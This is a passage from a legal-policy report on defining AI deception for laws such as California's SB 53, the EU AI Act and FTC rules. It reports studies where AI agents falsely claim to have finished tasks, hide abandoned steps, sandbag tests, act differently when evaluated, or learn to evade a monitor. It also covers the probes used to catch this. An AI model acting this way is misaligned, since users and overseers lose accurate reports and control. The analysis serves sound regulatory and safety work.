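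A small game between two players, S and T, illustrates this. S is strong nine times out of ten and weak otherwise, and only S knows which. S either defends or retreats, and T sees that move before deciding whether to attack. T wants to attack only if S is weak. S gets 2 points for avoiding an attack, and 1 point for defending if it is strong or retreating if it is weak.

If a weak S retreats, it reveals that it is weak, so T attacks and S gets 1 point. If it defends, T holds back and S gets 2 points, so S always defends. T is right to hold back, because a defending S is strong 90 percent of the time.

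When S is weak, all three conditions hold. T believes that S is strong, meaning that T acts as if it had seen proof of strength and would have attacked if it had seen proof of weakness. S does not believe that it is strong. S also intends T not to attack, because if T could never attack, a weak S would retreat and collect 3 points. Intention here is defined by how S's behavior would change in a different situation, so an experimenter can test for it without looking inside the system. A program can check every situation in a game this small, but Sahbane and colleagues warn that this may be unworkable for larger problems.

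The two definitions give these results in four cases that a drafter might consider:

| Example | Park and colleagues | Ward's definition |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot cites a court case that does not exist | Outside, if it is an isolated error | Outside, unless the system acts as though the case does not exist |
| A chatbot writes dialogue for a lying character in a novel | Outside, because the reader knows it is fiction | Outside, for the same reason |
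| A poker program bluffs | Inside | Inside |
| A system reports work that it did not do | Inside, if it is part of a pattern that serves another outcome | Inside, if tests establish both belief and intention |

Factual errors are harder to exclude than the table suggests. Park and colleagues count a language model's repetition of common misconceptions as deception, such as the idea that cracking your knuckles may cause arthritis, because the model learned to imitate human text rather than to be accurate. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) uses an even broader definition, covering outputs that "reliably mislead other parties", and lists repeated errors in the training data among the causes. A reporting law that adopted this wording would require developers to report every persistent mistake.

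Fiction is harder to distinguish from deception when a test assigns the model a role. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) consider it unclear whether a model playing a deceptive character is trying to deceive or just following instructions. Park and colleagues argue that a model that adopts a deceptive role can still cause harm. A drafter can avoid much of this dispute by asking whether the role-play misled a real person about real events.

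Both definitions are too broad for legal purposes because they cover bluffing in poker. Pluribus, a poker program developed by Meta and Carnegie Mellon University, bluffed human players into folding. The rules of poker allow this, so regulators don't need reports of it.

Drafters would most want to cover false reports of completed work, but one transcript of such a report may not satisfy either Park's or Ward's definition. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested agents, AI systems that take a series of actions with tools to reach a goal. In one run, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was asked to clean up an email account. It used up its query quota without deleting anything, then reported that it had deleted all the eligible threads. Someone applying Park's definition would have to show that this was part of a pattern, while someone applying Ward's would have to rerun the task with the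 user's reaction fixed in advance and see whether the report became honest.

In *AI Deception: Risks, Dynamics, and Controls*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025) try to define deception without referring to intention. They ask whether a system's output leads someone to a belief, and then to an action, that benefits the system. To separate deception from ordinary error, they look for false output that becomes more likely as it becomes more useful to the system, recurs in similar situations, and measurably changes what people do. Their formal definition still attributes a mental state to the system, because it compares the recipient's belief with the system's own. Establishing the first two signs also takes repeated trials, whereas a company with 15 days to file a report has to classify a single event.

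Zhang and colleagues use a definition that suits single events better. They count a report as deceptive if it materially misleads the user about the task, the agent's actions or the outcome, and they check it against a record of what the agent did. They distinguish falsification (a false claim), concealment (leaving out a material fact) and equivocation (evasive wording). For concealment and equivocation, the record must show that the agent already had the relevant information. If a program returned an error at one step, the agent could have known about it only from the next step onward. This requirement depends on what information had reached the agent, which can be checked in a log, rather than on what the agent believed.

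### The elements of SB 53's trigger

SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and the last is deception by a frontier model. In AGORA's copy of the statute, the definition of this incident has six elements, all of which must be present.

| Element | What it leaves out | Does SB 53 define it? |
|---|---|---|
| A "frontier model" | Models below the computing threshold, including most distilled models | Yes |
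| "uses deceptive techniques" | Accidents, open disobedience and the mere ability to deceive | No |
| "against the frontier developer" | Deception of customers, the public or other companies | Only "frontier developer" |
| "to subvert the controls or monitoring" of the developer | Lies that have nothing to do with oversight | No |
| "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" | Deception that testers set out to provoke | No |
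| "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk" | Deception that reveals no added danger on that scale | Only "catastrophic risk" |

The statute doesn't specify whether omitting information counts as using "deceptive techniques." For example, a model might send its developer an accurate list of nine actions but omit a tenth. The word "techniques" could also imply some sophistication, and a company might argue that one false sentence doesn't qualify.

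A developer is usually a company that supervises its models through employees, contractors and software, which increasingly includes other AI models. Smith and colleagues discuss an experiment in which researchers trained a model to summarize loan applications, rewarded it for favoring certain nationalities and penalized it whenever a monitor found that a summary mentioned nationality. The model learned to favor those applicants in ways that the monitor missed. If a frontier model did the same to its developer's monitor, it might not have given any person a false belief, and the company could argue that the model had deceived only a program. The statute would be clearer if it stated that misleading the developer's monitoring software counts as deceiving the developer.

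"Controls or monitoring" can mean only access permissions, activity logs and the means to shut a model down, or it can include every instruction to the model and every review of its work. For example, a model might tell an engineer at the company that its new code passed all the tests, although it never ran them. The false report is poor workmanship if the tests check the layout of a web page, but it disables a safety control if they check whether another model will refuse to help with weapons. Only the statute's requirement of catastrophic risk separates the two cases. It is also unclear whether "to subvert" refers to a purpose or a result, which is part of the wider problem of proving intent.

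SB 53 also requires large frontier developers to describe in their safety frameworks how they manage the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms" during internal use. This wording is broader than the deception trigger. It would cover a model that openly switches off a monitor, which the deception trigger would not, because the model hasn't deceived anyone.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. The evaluation exclusion applies only if the test's designers meant to elicit deception. Suppose a model sandbags, meaning it deliberately does badly, on a test of its knowledge of biological weapons. The exclusion would not apply, because the testers wanted to measure knowledge. A hidden ability to help make weapons could well show increased catastrophic risk, but it is unclear whether such a test is part of the developer's "monitoring". If the same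 model sandbagged in a test for sandbagging, the company would not have to report it.

**Materially increased catastrophic risk.** The statute requires materiality three times. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and *material* risk that a model will *materially* contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident of a listed kind. The deception must also show that this risk has *materially* increased. The statute sets no baseline for the increase, which could be the developer's last risk assessment, the previous version of the model, or the same model without the deception.

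Suppose a model spends $200 of its developer's money on cloud computing without permission and conceals the purchase. The loss is trivial, but a model that conceals one action may conceal others, and one of the listed kinds of catastrophe is a model evading its developer's control. The word "demonstrates" favors judging the episode by what it reveals about the model rather than by the damage it did. On that reading, the company might have to report the purchase. A company that considered only the loss would not report it, and the text does not clearly rule out that approach.

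The 15-day reporting deadline runs from the developer's discovery of the incident, so it does not start while the developer remains deceived. The trigger can therefore cover only deception that failed or later came to light, however well its terms are drafted.

### From Executive Order 14110 to the FRONTIER Act

Executive Order 14110 treated deception as a capability. Its main definition of a dual-use foundation model, quoted in *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, included "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation" as one of the dangerous tasks. A model could meet this definition without ever having deceived anyone, and a test designed to elicit deception would have been a good way to check whether a model met it.

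A definition based on capability gives earlier warning, but it may cover too much. Park and colleagues proposed that regulators treat AI systems capable of deception as at least "high risk". Any competent language model can write a convincing lie, so this rule, read literally, would cover nearly all of them. The executive order avoided this by requiring high performance and a serious risk, and SB 53 avoids it by requiring an actual event. SB 53 also dropped the word "obfuscation", which would have helped with cases where a model buries a relevant fact in confusing detail without stating anything false.

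SB 53 reached its final form in September 2025, after opponents pressed for changes. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the amended bill, lists the concessions, which include limiting certain categories of critical safety incident to those that actually result in harm. According to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a commentary on the signed law, loss of control and incidents involving stolen or altered model weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) now count only if they result in death or bodily injury.

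The deception category has no such condition. The remaining category, harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, requires harm by definition, though the harm may be to property alone. Deception is therefore the only critical safety incident that SB 53 requires a developer to report even if it has caused no harm. This makes reports of deception the main early warning that the law's incident reporting provides, and makes the vagueness of the category's terms a more serious problem.

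The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act, unlike the state laws, left deceptive techniques out of its definition of a critical safety incident, although the definition required no actual harm. A developer whose model had falsified its activity logs would have had to fit the event into another category. That would have been difficult if staff could still stop the model and nobody had tampered with its weights.

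The July 22 text of the FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House of Representatives bill, repeats California's wording on deception almost exactly. It changes "a frontier model that uses" to "a frontier model using", which improves the grammar because an incident is an event, not a model. The bill does not define the terms that California left undefined.

The FRONTIER Act's more important change is in the neighboring categories, which include any "loss of control" of a frontier model, with no requirement of death or injury and no mention of catastrophic risk. If a model's deception defeats its developer's controls, the developer might have to report a loss of control even if it could not show a material increase in catastrophic risk. The deception category would then matter mainly for failed attempts and for deception that affected monitoring but not control. The size of the overlap depends on the meaning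 of "loss of control", which the bill does not define.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal use a different term, "scheming behavior", in their bill S. 2938. Smith and colleagues describe scheming as the use of strategic deception to subvert safety evaluations and control mechanisms. The research term has much the same target as SB 53's trigger, but it plainly includes sandbagging on a safety test, a question California left open. It is also harder to prove, because strategic deception means systematically trying to cause a false belief in order to achieve something, and the everyday word "scheming" also implies a plan. A company could dispute a report of scheming by arguing that its model had no plan, whereas "deceptive techniques" leaves more room to judge the behavior itself.

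### Measured rates of deception

Zhang and colleagues measured how often agents mislead the people they work for. They started with 257 everyday tasks in a simulated set of applications, such as returning a purchase or organizing a playlist, and wrote 477 versions that put the agent under pressure. The pressure took six forms:

- an instruction from an apparent authority
- a notice threatening the agent's future use
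- a commercial preference for certain options
- a broken tool or file
- a user's mistaken premise or competing preference
- a limit on the number of queries

In every version, the agent could respond honestly, such as by telling the user that something had failed. In one task, the agent had to return a cabinet and forward the return label to a friend, but the attached label was unreadable. One agent told the user this. Another wrote a text file, gave it the label's filename, sent it and reported that it had sent the printable label. The second agent got a higher score for completing the task, so a developer that trained agents on such scores would reward the false report.

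An AI judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, compared each agent's reports with the record of its actions and voted three times on each run.

| Model | Released | Runs with a clear verdict | Judged deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 472 | 0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 405 | 1.73% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | September 2026 | 466 | 2.15% |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | September 2026 | 465 | 6.24% |
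| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 466 | 12.66% |
| GLM 5.3 FlashX | September 2026 | 465 | 14.19% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 414 | 14.98% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | September 2026 | 468 | 16.45% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 459 | 24.84% |

Across all nine models, the judge found deception in 424 of 4,080 runs, or about one in ten. Of the 414 cases it could classify, 343 were falsification, 69 concealment and 2 equivocation. A legal definition limited to false statements would have excluded about one in six of these. In one concealment case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked to add songs to a playlist and remove others. It added the songs but abandoned the removals after a notice threatened its future eligibility, then marked the task complete and reported only the additions.

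These rates are less exact than they look. The judge reached no clear verdict on 72 of GPT-6 Astra's 477 runs, and if all 72 were deceptive, its rate would be nearly 17 percent. Even Claude Opus 5's result is statistically compatible with a true rate of about 0.6 percent, assuming the runs were independent. Gemini 3.8 Flash also judged its own runs. The headline rates cover only the versions with pressure, so they do not show how much of the deception the pressure caused.

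How often a model deceives also depends on circumstances. Zhang and colleagues reran 24 tasks in which Gemini 3.8 Flash had deceived the user after receiving an authority's notice at the start, this time delaying the notice. When the notice arrived at the second turn, the judge found deception in 12 of 23 runs. Some of that drop is probably chance, because they had picked tasks where deception had already occurred. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about any law that would classify a model as deceptive based on one test score.

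None of the 424 deceptive runs would be a critical safety incident under SB 53. The agents misled simulated users about playlists and parcels in an evaluation designed to elicit misleading reports, and no developer's controls were at risk. The benchmark shows that current models produce false accounts of their own work, but it doesn't measure how often they do so to escape supervision.

Research on scheming is closer to what the trigger covers. Smith and colleagues write that models show early signs of the ability to scheme, and they cite a 2025 study by Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, and OpenAI as evidence that modern training techniques do not reduce the rate of scheming to zero. These findings support having a trigger, but much of the evidence also comes from tests that researchers built to provoke scheming, which SB 53 excludes from reporting.

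Detection tools could help developers discover the cases that the law does cover. Zhang and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that read a neural network's internal activity, to recognize deceptive reports. They replayed transcripts from Gemini models through a different, openly available model and examined the activity there. The probe ranked a run with falsification as more suspicious than one without about 98 percent of the time. But when they set it to raise false alarms on 1 percent of innocent turns, it caught 19 percent of the falsified runs. At 2 percent, it caught 57 percent. A developer monitoring millions of interactions would want an even lower false alarm rate, so it would probably miss many cases.

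### Whether these findings read too much into behavior

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, argues that researchers often infer a deceptive process from output that merely looks deceptive. He imagines a system that tosses two coins. The first determines whether it trades on insider information, and the second whether it admits this to the user. A quarter of the time, the system trades without admitting it. A researcher who looked only at the outcome would call those runs deceitful, although the effect on the user played no part in producing the silence.

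Language models also involve chance, because the software often picks each word at random from several likely ones. A model may strongly favor the truthful answer and still occasionally produce a false one. Shkolnikov would therefore look at how the model scores the possible answers before one is picked. If it favors a false answer, he would then check whether it does so because the falsehood is useful. For example, denying a trade that took place protects the system's gains, but admitting to one that never took place gains it nothing. A model that favors only the useful falsehood shows some evidence of deceit, while one that favors both may just be unreliable.

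Even then, Shkolnikov argues, the strategy may not be the model's own. In an experiment by Scheurer and colleagues, GPT-4 played an investment manager under pressure to perform, traded on an insider tip and hid this from its fictional boss. The researchers didn't tell it to lie, but they supplied the role, the pressure and the opportunity. Shkolnikov compares such a model to a person reading from a misleading script.

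His own experiments, on two families of openly available models, support part of the objection. Some behavior looked deceptive but arose without the process that researchers might have inferred from it. Other tests gave direct evidence that the model's preference for a misleading answer depended on what the recipient knew. The paper is a preprint by a single independent researcher, but its conclusion is moderate. It concludes that deceptive behavior can be evidence of a deceptive process, but that the two still need separate proof.

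Smith and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by comparing AI with animals. An opossum that plays dead misleads a predator by instinct, while a poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will think. To tell which one a model resembles, researchers have to change what the other party appears to know and see whether the model's behavior changes. Smith and colleagues argue that the field has too few examples that anyone can confidently label as strategic deception.

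Park and colleagues anticipated this kind of objection, arguing that debates over definitions give little comfort if AI systems systematically spread false beliefs, and that philosophical disagreement should not delay a response. Shkolnikov accepts that deceptive behavior can do harm whatever produces it. Park and colleagues' argument is persuasive for a reporting law, because a false log entry that hides a dangerous action leaves the developer unaware of it whether the model planned the entry, copied a pattern from its training data or produced it by chance.

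The process behind the behavior matters more after the initial report. Smith and colleagues point out that developers can measure a tendency such as flattery and train it away, but a model that deceives strategically might also subvert the measurement and the training. A law could therefore base the initial report on observable facts and require the developer to investigate the cause later. SB 53 already lets developers amend a report when they learn more, but it does not require them to investigate.

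A drafter who took this approach could define a deceptive technique as *a false or materially incomplete account of a model's actions, given after the model had received information showing the account to be wrong*. This definition excludes poker bluffs, fictional dialogue and mistakes about the outside world, but covers the false report about deleted emails. SB 53's other elements would still exclude the email case, because the model misled a user and not its developer.

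The definition would still cover some innocent failures, such as when a model loses track of an error message in a long record and leaves it out of a summary. That is tolerable if such a failure leads only to a report, and only when it has also affected a safety control. The definition would miss sandbagging, because a model that deliberately fails a test gives no account of its actions. A separate clause could cover performance below a model's known ability, but the developer would need other evidence of that ability, such as the model's results on similar tasks.

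## Defining deception of users and the public

Checking a model's account of its actions against a log would not much help a customer whom a chatbot misleads about a price. A developer has records and staff who can investigate, while a customer usually has only the conversation on the screen. The legal concern with developers is that they might lose oversight of a dangerous model, whereas customers may lose money, health or the chance to make an informed choice. Investigators also need different evidence, because they have to compare what the system told people with the truth and then ask how an ordinary person would have understood it. Consumer law has used that test for decades without settling what the speaker believed, so it avoids much of the dispute over whether a model can intend anything.

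### The EU ban on harmful manipulation and deception

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act has banned certain manipulative and deceptive AI systems since February 2025. That month the European Commission issued guidelines that divide the article into four conditions, all of which must hold:

- Someone places the system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
- The system deploys subliminal techniques, which work outside a person's awareness, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
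- The techniques have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting behavior. They appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and people decide something they otherwise would not have.
- The distorted behavior causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

A plausible causal link must also connect the technique, the distortion and the harm.

The Act does not define "deceptive techniques". The Commission reads the phrase to mean presenting false or misleading information with the aim or effect of deceiving people and influencing their behavior in a way that undermines their autonomy. The Commission applies "purposefully manipulative" even to a system that learned manipulation from its training data without anyone intending it. The ban does not cover incidental manipulative behavior if the provider has taken suitable precautions.

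In one of the Commission's examples, a provider builds a well-being chatbot to encourage healthy habits, but the chatbot exploits some users' vulnerabilities and pushes them to exercise excessively without rest or water. These users follow advice they would not otherwise have followed, and one could have a heart attack. If the provider took no suitable precautions, the ban applies even though it meant well.

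Authorities normally judge distortion by considering the average member of the group the system affects, an approach the Commission takes from EU consumer law. An average is less informative when a system tailors its messages to each user, so the Commission also lets authorities examine the effect on a particular person.

Significant harm can be physical, psychological or financial. Whether harm is significant depends on its severity, scale, duration and reversibility, and on how vulnerable the affected people are. Bruises and temporary discomfort normally don't qualify, but encouragement to self-harm does. The Commission concludes that authorities should read the bans narrowly because violations carry the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover.

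Under the guidelines, hallucination, a generative model's unintended production of false information, may fall outside "deceptive techniques", particularly if the provider has warned users, built in safeguards and kept the system out of sensitive settings such as health, education and elections. This approach is clearer than the research definitions that count persistent errors as deception, though it depends on the provider's conduct as well as the model's.

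A less convincing example is a system that recognizes when it is being evaluated and suspends its undesired behavior until the evaluation ends. The Commission lists this as a deceptive technique, but the person deceived is a tester. The example would meet the other conditions only if the tester made a distorted decision, such as approving the system for release, that led to significant harm. A provision on deceiving developers fits the case better.

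### Lawful persuasion

The ban does not cover lawful persuasion. The Commission describes persuasion as open influence that gives people accurate information and leaves them free to choose, and manipulation as mostly covert influence that often benefits the manipulator at the person's expense.

| System | Commission's view | Deciding feature |
|---|---|---|
| Makes personal recommendations with a transparent algorithm and user controls | Persuasion | Openness |
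| Steers choices with images too brief to notice | Manipulation | Concealment |
| Analyzes customers' emotions, with their knowledge, to improve support | Persuasion | Openness and shared interest |
| Secretly reads emotions to offer higher prices when a customer is likely to buy | Manipulation | Concealment and harm to the customer's interests |
| Teaches a language with subliminal techniques that users have freely accepted | Not manipulative | Informed consent |
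| Uses subliminal techniques to help users stop smoking | Outside the ban | No significant harm |
| Sends staff fake phishing messages as security training | Outside the ban | No significant harm |

A covert technique alone is therefore not a violation, and the harm condition excludes much conduct that most people would call manipulative. Advertising is also not unlawful in itself, even when AI personalizes it.

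The ban is hardest to apply to companion apps, which the guidelines use as examples of both prohibited and permitted systems. They illustrate psychological harm with an app that uses emotional cues to make people dependent, with a risk of suicidal behavior. An app with human-like features that only makes users more engaged falls outside the ban, provided it is not reasonably likely to cause serious harm or an unhealthy attachment. The two apps could be almost identical at launch, so a provider would have to predict how users' feelings will develop over months.

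### Guidance and enforcement since 2025

On August 2, 2026, national authorities and the EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce the bans, according to IBTimes UK's *Chatbots Must Now Confess They're AI and Deepfakes Need Labels*. Denmark's digital agency, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, announced in *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026) that it had finished its first inspections for prohibited practices. Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that member states compared their experience with the bans at a meeting in November. By early December, however, no authority appeared to have published a decision applying Article 5(1)(a).

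The courts have not clarified the ban either. Smith's *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts* (2026) identified two cases at the EU's Court of Justice that invoke the Act, but both concern Article 86, on the right to an explanation of certain decisions. The main interpretation is still the Commission's guidelines, which *Boundaries Of AI* (2026), a note by the law firm Simont Braun, describes as non-binding.

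Newer EU measures rely less on proving what happened in someone's mind. Since December 2, 2026, the Act has also banned AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. An authority enforcing the new bans can examine the images a system produces without having to show that the system distorted anyone's decision. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply* announced draft guidelines to complement the existing ones.

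The European Commission proposed the EU KIDS Act in September 2026. According to Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, the Act would require providers of AI companions accessible to minors to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". The duty would also apply to some general chatbots. Because it concerns design, a provider could breach it without making a false statement. Providers would still have to predict which designs are likely to create dependency. Roeingh asks where engagement ends and dependency begins, and how a company can test for a harm that may emerge only over time.

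### The Federal Trade Commission's test

In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) explained what it considers deceptive in a policy statement, FTC (1983), that still guides its cases. As restated in FTC (2016), a representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably under the circumstances and is material, meaning likely to affect their conduct or decisions about a product.

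A shoe shop's chatbot might tell a customer that she can return worn shoes within 90 days, when the shop's policy is to accept only unworn shoes, within 14 days.

The chatbot's express claim was **likely to mislead** because it was false and its meaning is not in doubt. For some implied claims, the FTC requires outside evidence, such as a survey, that reasonable consumers understand them in the way it alleges. It might require that evidence if a chatbot had answered "Don't worry, we look after our customers." Omissions can also mislead, for instance if the chatbot described the 90 days accurately but left out a fee that cancelled most of the refund.

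**A reasonable consumer.** Most people would expect a shop's own chatbot to know its refund policy. An interpretation can be reasonable even if only a significant minority of consumers share it. A small notice that "AI can make mistakes" might not help the shop, because the FTC has long treated fine print as unlikely to correct a clear false claim. The result would probably change if the customer had told the chatbot to invent the most generous policy possible.

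**Material.** Refund terms affect whether people buy shoes without trying them on, so the claim is almost certainly material.

The shop can lose under this test even if it did not intend to deceive anyone. The FTC also does not have to prove actual injury, according to an outline of advertising law from NYIPLA, a New York association of intellectual property lawyers. The agency would be unlikely to pursue one bad answer, because its cases usually concern conduct that affects many consumers. It would be more likely to act if thousands of customers got the same answer, and the company's chat logs would show how often that happened.

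Article 5(1)(a) would probably not cover the invented policy, because the answer looks like an incidental hallucination and losing the price of a pair of shoes is unlikely to count as significant harm. EU consumer law fits better because its test is whether a practice is likely to affect the average consumer's transactions, and it does not require significant harm.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal decided a very similar case under a different rule. The airline's chatbot told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after buying his ticket, although the airline's policy did not allow this. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this, found that the airline had failed to take reasonable care over the chatbot's accuracy, and awarded him about C$650 in damages. A drafter can rule out Air Canada's argument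 by stating that a business makes every representation its chatbot makes to customers.

### California's bot and companion-chatbot laws

Some laws address only a user's false belief that they are talking to a human. California passed one in 2018 for automated accounts and another, SB 243, in 2025 for companion chatbots.

| | 2018 bot law | SB 243 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Anyone using an automated online account to communicate with people in California | Operators that offer a companion chatbot platform to users in California |
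| Mental element | Intent to mislead about the bot's artificial identity, in order to knowingly deceive the person about the message's content | None |
| Required purpose | To encourage a sale or influence a vote | None |
| When the law applies | When the person using the bot has the required intent and purpose | When a reasonable person would be misled into believing that the chatbot is human |
| Role of disclosure | It protects the person using the bot from liability | It is the duty itself |

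A companion app's character might claim to a user to be a nurse in Fresno. The 2018 law covers this only if the operator is trying to sell something or win a vote, and even then someone must prove the operator's intent. Under SB 243, the operator must give a clear notice if a reasonable person would believe the claim. The California Legislature's *CA SB243* uses "would", but the law firm Skadden's summary, *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025), uses "could". The difference matters because many chatbots could occasionally fool a reasonable person.

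It is less clear which chatbots SB 243 covers than what test it applies. According to Skadden, a companion chatbot is an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, for example by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. The law excludes chatbots used only for customer service, such as the shoe shop's, as well as some video game characters and voice-controlled devices.

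A general assistant may meet the definition even if most people use it to write emails, because the definition depends on what the assistant can do. In *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*, the Future of Privacy Forum expects uncertainty about such products to continue. The law firm ZwillGen sees even the exclusions as a sign of the law's breadth, since some apply only if the system cannot engage with emotional or sensitive subjects.

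The breadth of SB 243's definition matters because the law requires more than a notice. It also bars operators from running a companion chatbot without a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and it lets people sue for at least $1,000. A narrower definition could cover products that companies design or market for companionship, plus general assistants that a substantial number of people use that way. Identifying those assistants would require usage data, which only operators have.

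The EU's disclosure rule, Article 50(1) of the AI Act, starts from the opposite presumption. Since August 2026, people must be told that they are dealing with AI unless this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. Mondaq's *Same NPC, Different Rules*, a lawyer's article on computer-controlled characters in video games, reports that under the Commission's guidelines, AI may be obvious in a single-player game but not in an online customer service chat. The two rules differ when a reasonable person would be unsure whether they are dealing with AI. The EU requires a notice in that case because the AI is not obvious, while California arguably does not, because an unsure person has not been misled.

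### False statements by developers

A developer can also mislead the public about its models. SB 53 bars frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading" statement about catastrophic risk from their frontier models or how they manage that risk. It also bars large frontier developers from making such statements about their compliance with their own safety frameworks. The law excuses a statement that was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances.

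The excuse requires the developer to have acted both in good faith and reasonably. If a developer announces that its model cannot help an amateur make a pathogen, and careful testing supports this, the statement is excused even if it proves wrong. A developer that sincerely believed the same thing but never tested the model acted in good faith, though probably not reasonably. A developer whose executives privately disbelieved the test results did not act in good faith. If the model deliberately failed the test, the developer's statement could be false without making the developer liable, but the excuse would no longer apply if the company repeated the claim after staff discovered the deception.

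The FTC's test has no comparable excuse. The difference is justified because a developer describing catastrophic risk is often making an uncertain prediction, while a shop can look up its own refund policy. Strict liability for mistakes would encourage developers to say as little as possible, which would defeat a law meant to increase transparency.

"Materially" is harder to interpret here than in consumer law. A false statement about refunds is material because it affects a purchase, but the people at risk from a catastrophe may never have bought the product. SB 53 does not specify whose decisions count. A drafter could define a material statement as one likely to affect the decisions of a regulator, an investor, a customer or an independent evaluator. The clause also covers only statements, so complete silence does not violate it, though a half-truth may. SB 53's separate publication duties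 have to address silence.

### Free-speech limits in the United States

The First Amendment limits how far a US law against deception can go. Under the overbreadth doctrine, a court may strike down an entire statute if a substantial number of its applications are unconstitutional relative to its legitimate ones. In *United States v. Stevens* (2010), the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on selling depictions of animal cruelty. Congress had been concerned about videos of people crushing small animals, but the ban also covered hunting videos sold where the hunt would have been illegal. A speech law that covers too much can therefore lose its valid applications too.

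The defendant in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), a member of a California water board, falsely claimed at a public meeting to have received the Medal of Honor. The Supreme Court struck down the federal law that made such lies a crime. Four justices found that a statement does not lose constitutional protection just because it is false, and that the government could have protected the medal's reputation in other ways, such as a public database of recipients. Two more justices applied a less strict test but agreed that the law was too broad. The ruling did not give lies as much protection as the truth. The law professor Eugene Volokh told The Washington Times (2024) that doing so would be another step.

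In 2013, Congress passed a narrower law that punishes anyone who fraudulently claims a military honor to obtain money, property or another tangible benefit. These added requirements turn a ban on lying into a ban on a kind of fraud, which the justices in *Alvarez* had treated as punishable.

California's AB 2839, a 2024 law on election deepfakes, lacked that connection to fraud. It banned the malicious distribution of "materially deceptive content" in the 120 days before an election, and in some cases for 60 days afterwards (JURIST, *Federal court blocks California law regulating deepfakes ahead of election*, 2024). Christopher Kohls, who had made an AI-generated parody of Kamala Harris, challenged the law. Judge John Mendez blocked most of it in October 2024, calling it "a hammer instead of a scalpel" (Associated Press, in Fortune, 2024), and struck it down in August 2025.

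Several parts of the law's wording contributed to the ruling against it. "Materially deceptive" depended on whether digitally altered media would falsely appear authentic, not on whether anyone lost money or a vote because of it. Any recipient could sue for damages, according to the ruling quoted in HLLI's *California Law Restricting “Materially Deceptive” Election-Related Deepfakes Violates First Amendment*. Bloomberg Law's *California Parody Labels Law Nixed Because They ‘Kill the Joke’* (2025) reports that the law both censored and compelled speech, because it allowed satire only with a label. It also covered fakes likely to harm a candidate but not flattering ones. Judge Mendez found that the law "discriminates based on content, viewpoint, and speaker", as quoted in Daily Journal's *Judge strikes down California deepfake law as unconstitutional* (2025).

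A companion law, AB 2655, required large platforms to remove or label election deepfakes. The law professor Goldman (2024) had criticized it as overbroad and vague, but Mendez did not decide whether it was. Legal Newsline reports that his ruling left the First Amendment arguments open and applied only to X and Rumble. Particle.news' *Federal Judge Strikes Down California’s Election Deepfake Ban* reports that the ruling rested on Section 230, the federal law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post. On that basis, better wording about deception would not have saved AB 2655.

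Narrower election rules are more likely to survive in court. After the 2024 injunction, the Los Angeles Times (2024) noted that another California law still required candidates and political action committees to disclose their use of AI in ads. That law applies to identifiable campaigns and does not ban content. A ban on deepfakes that give false voting dates or places would also be easier to defend. In *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018), the Supreme Court wrote that it did not doubt states' power to prohibit messages intended to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures.

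The same reasoning favors the FTC's test, because the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial speech. SB 243's notice requirement is also fairly safe, since courts more readily accept rules requiring a business to state a plain fact about its product. SB 53's ban on false statements is easiest to defend when applied to safety frameworks, reports to the state and marketing. It would be more vulnerable if California used it against a chief executive's opinion article on whether AI threatens humanity, because that article is part of a political debate. A drafter could avoid most of that risk by limiting the ban to statements of fact in legally required documents, communications with regulators, and material addressed to customers or investors.

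## Deciding whether intent is required, and whose

Many legal wrongs, such as fraud and murder, have a mental element, meaning something a person must have intended, known or disregarded. Anyone drafting a law on deceptive AI has to decide whether to require a mental element and whose state of mind counts. SB 53's deception trigger uses the ambiguous phrase "to subvert" and settles neither point.

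A statute can place a duty on one party and make it depend on another's intent. AI systems are not legal persons, so the duty has to fall on a company or an individual. But a company's duty could depend on what its model was trying to do, much as a zoo might have to report an animal that attacks a keeper but not one that injures a keeper by accident.

### Four clauses applied to one false report

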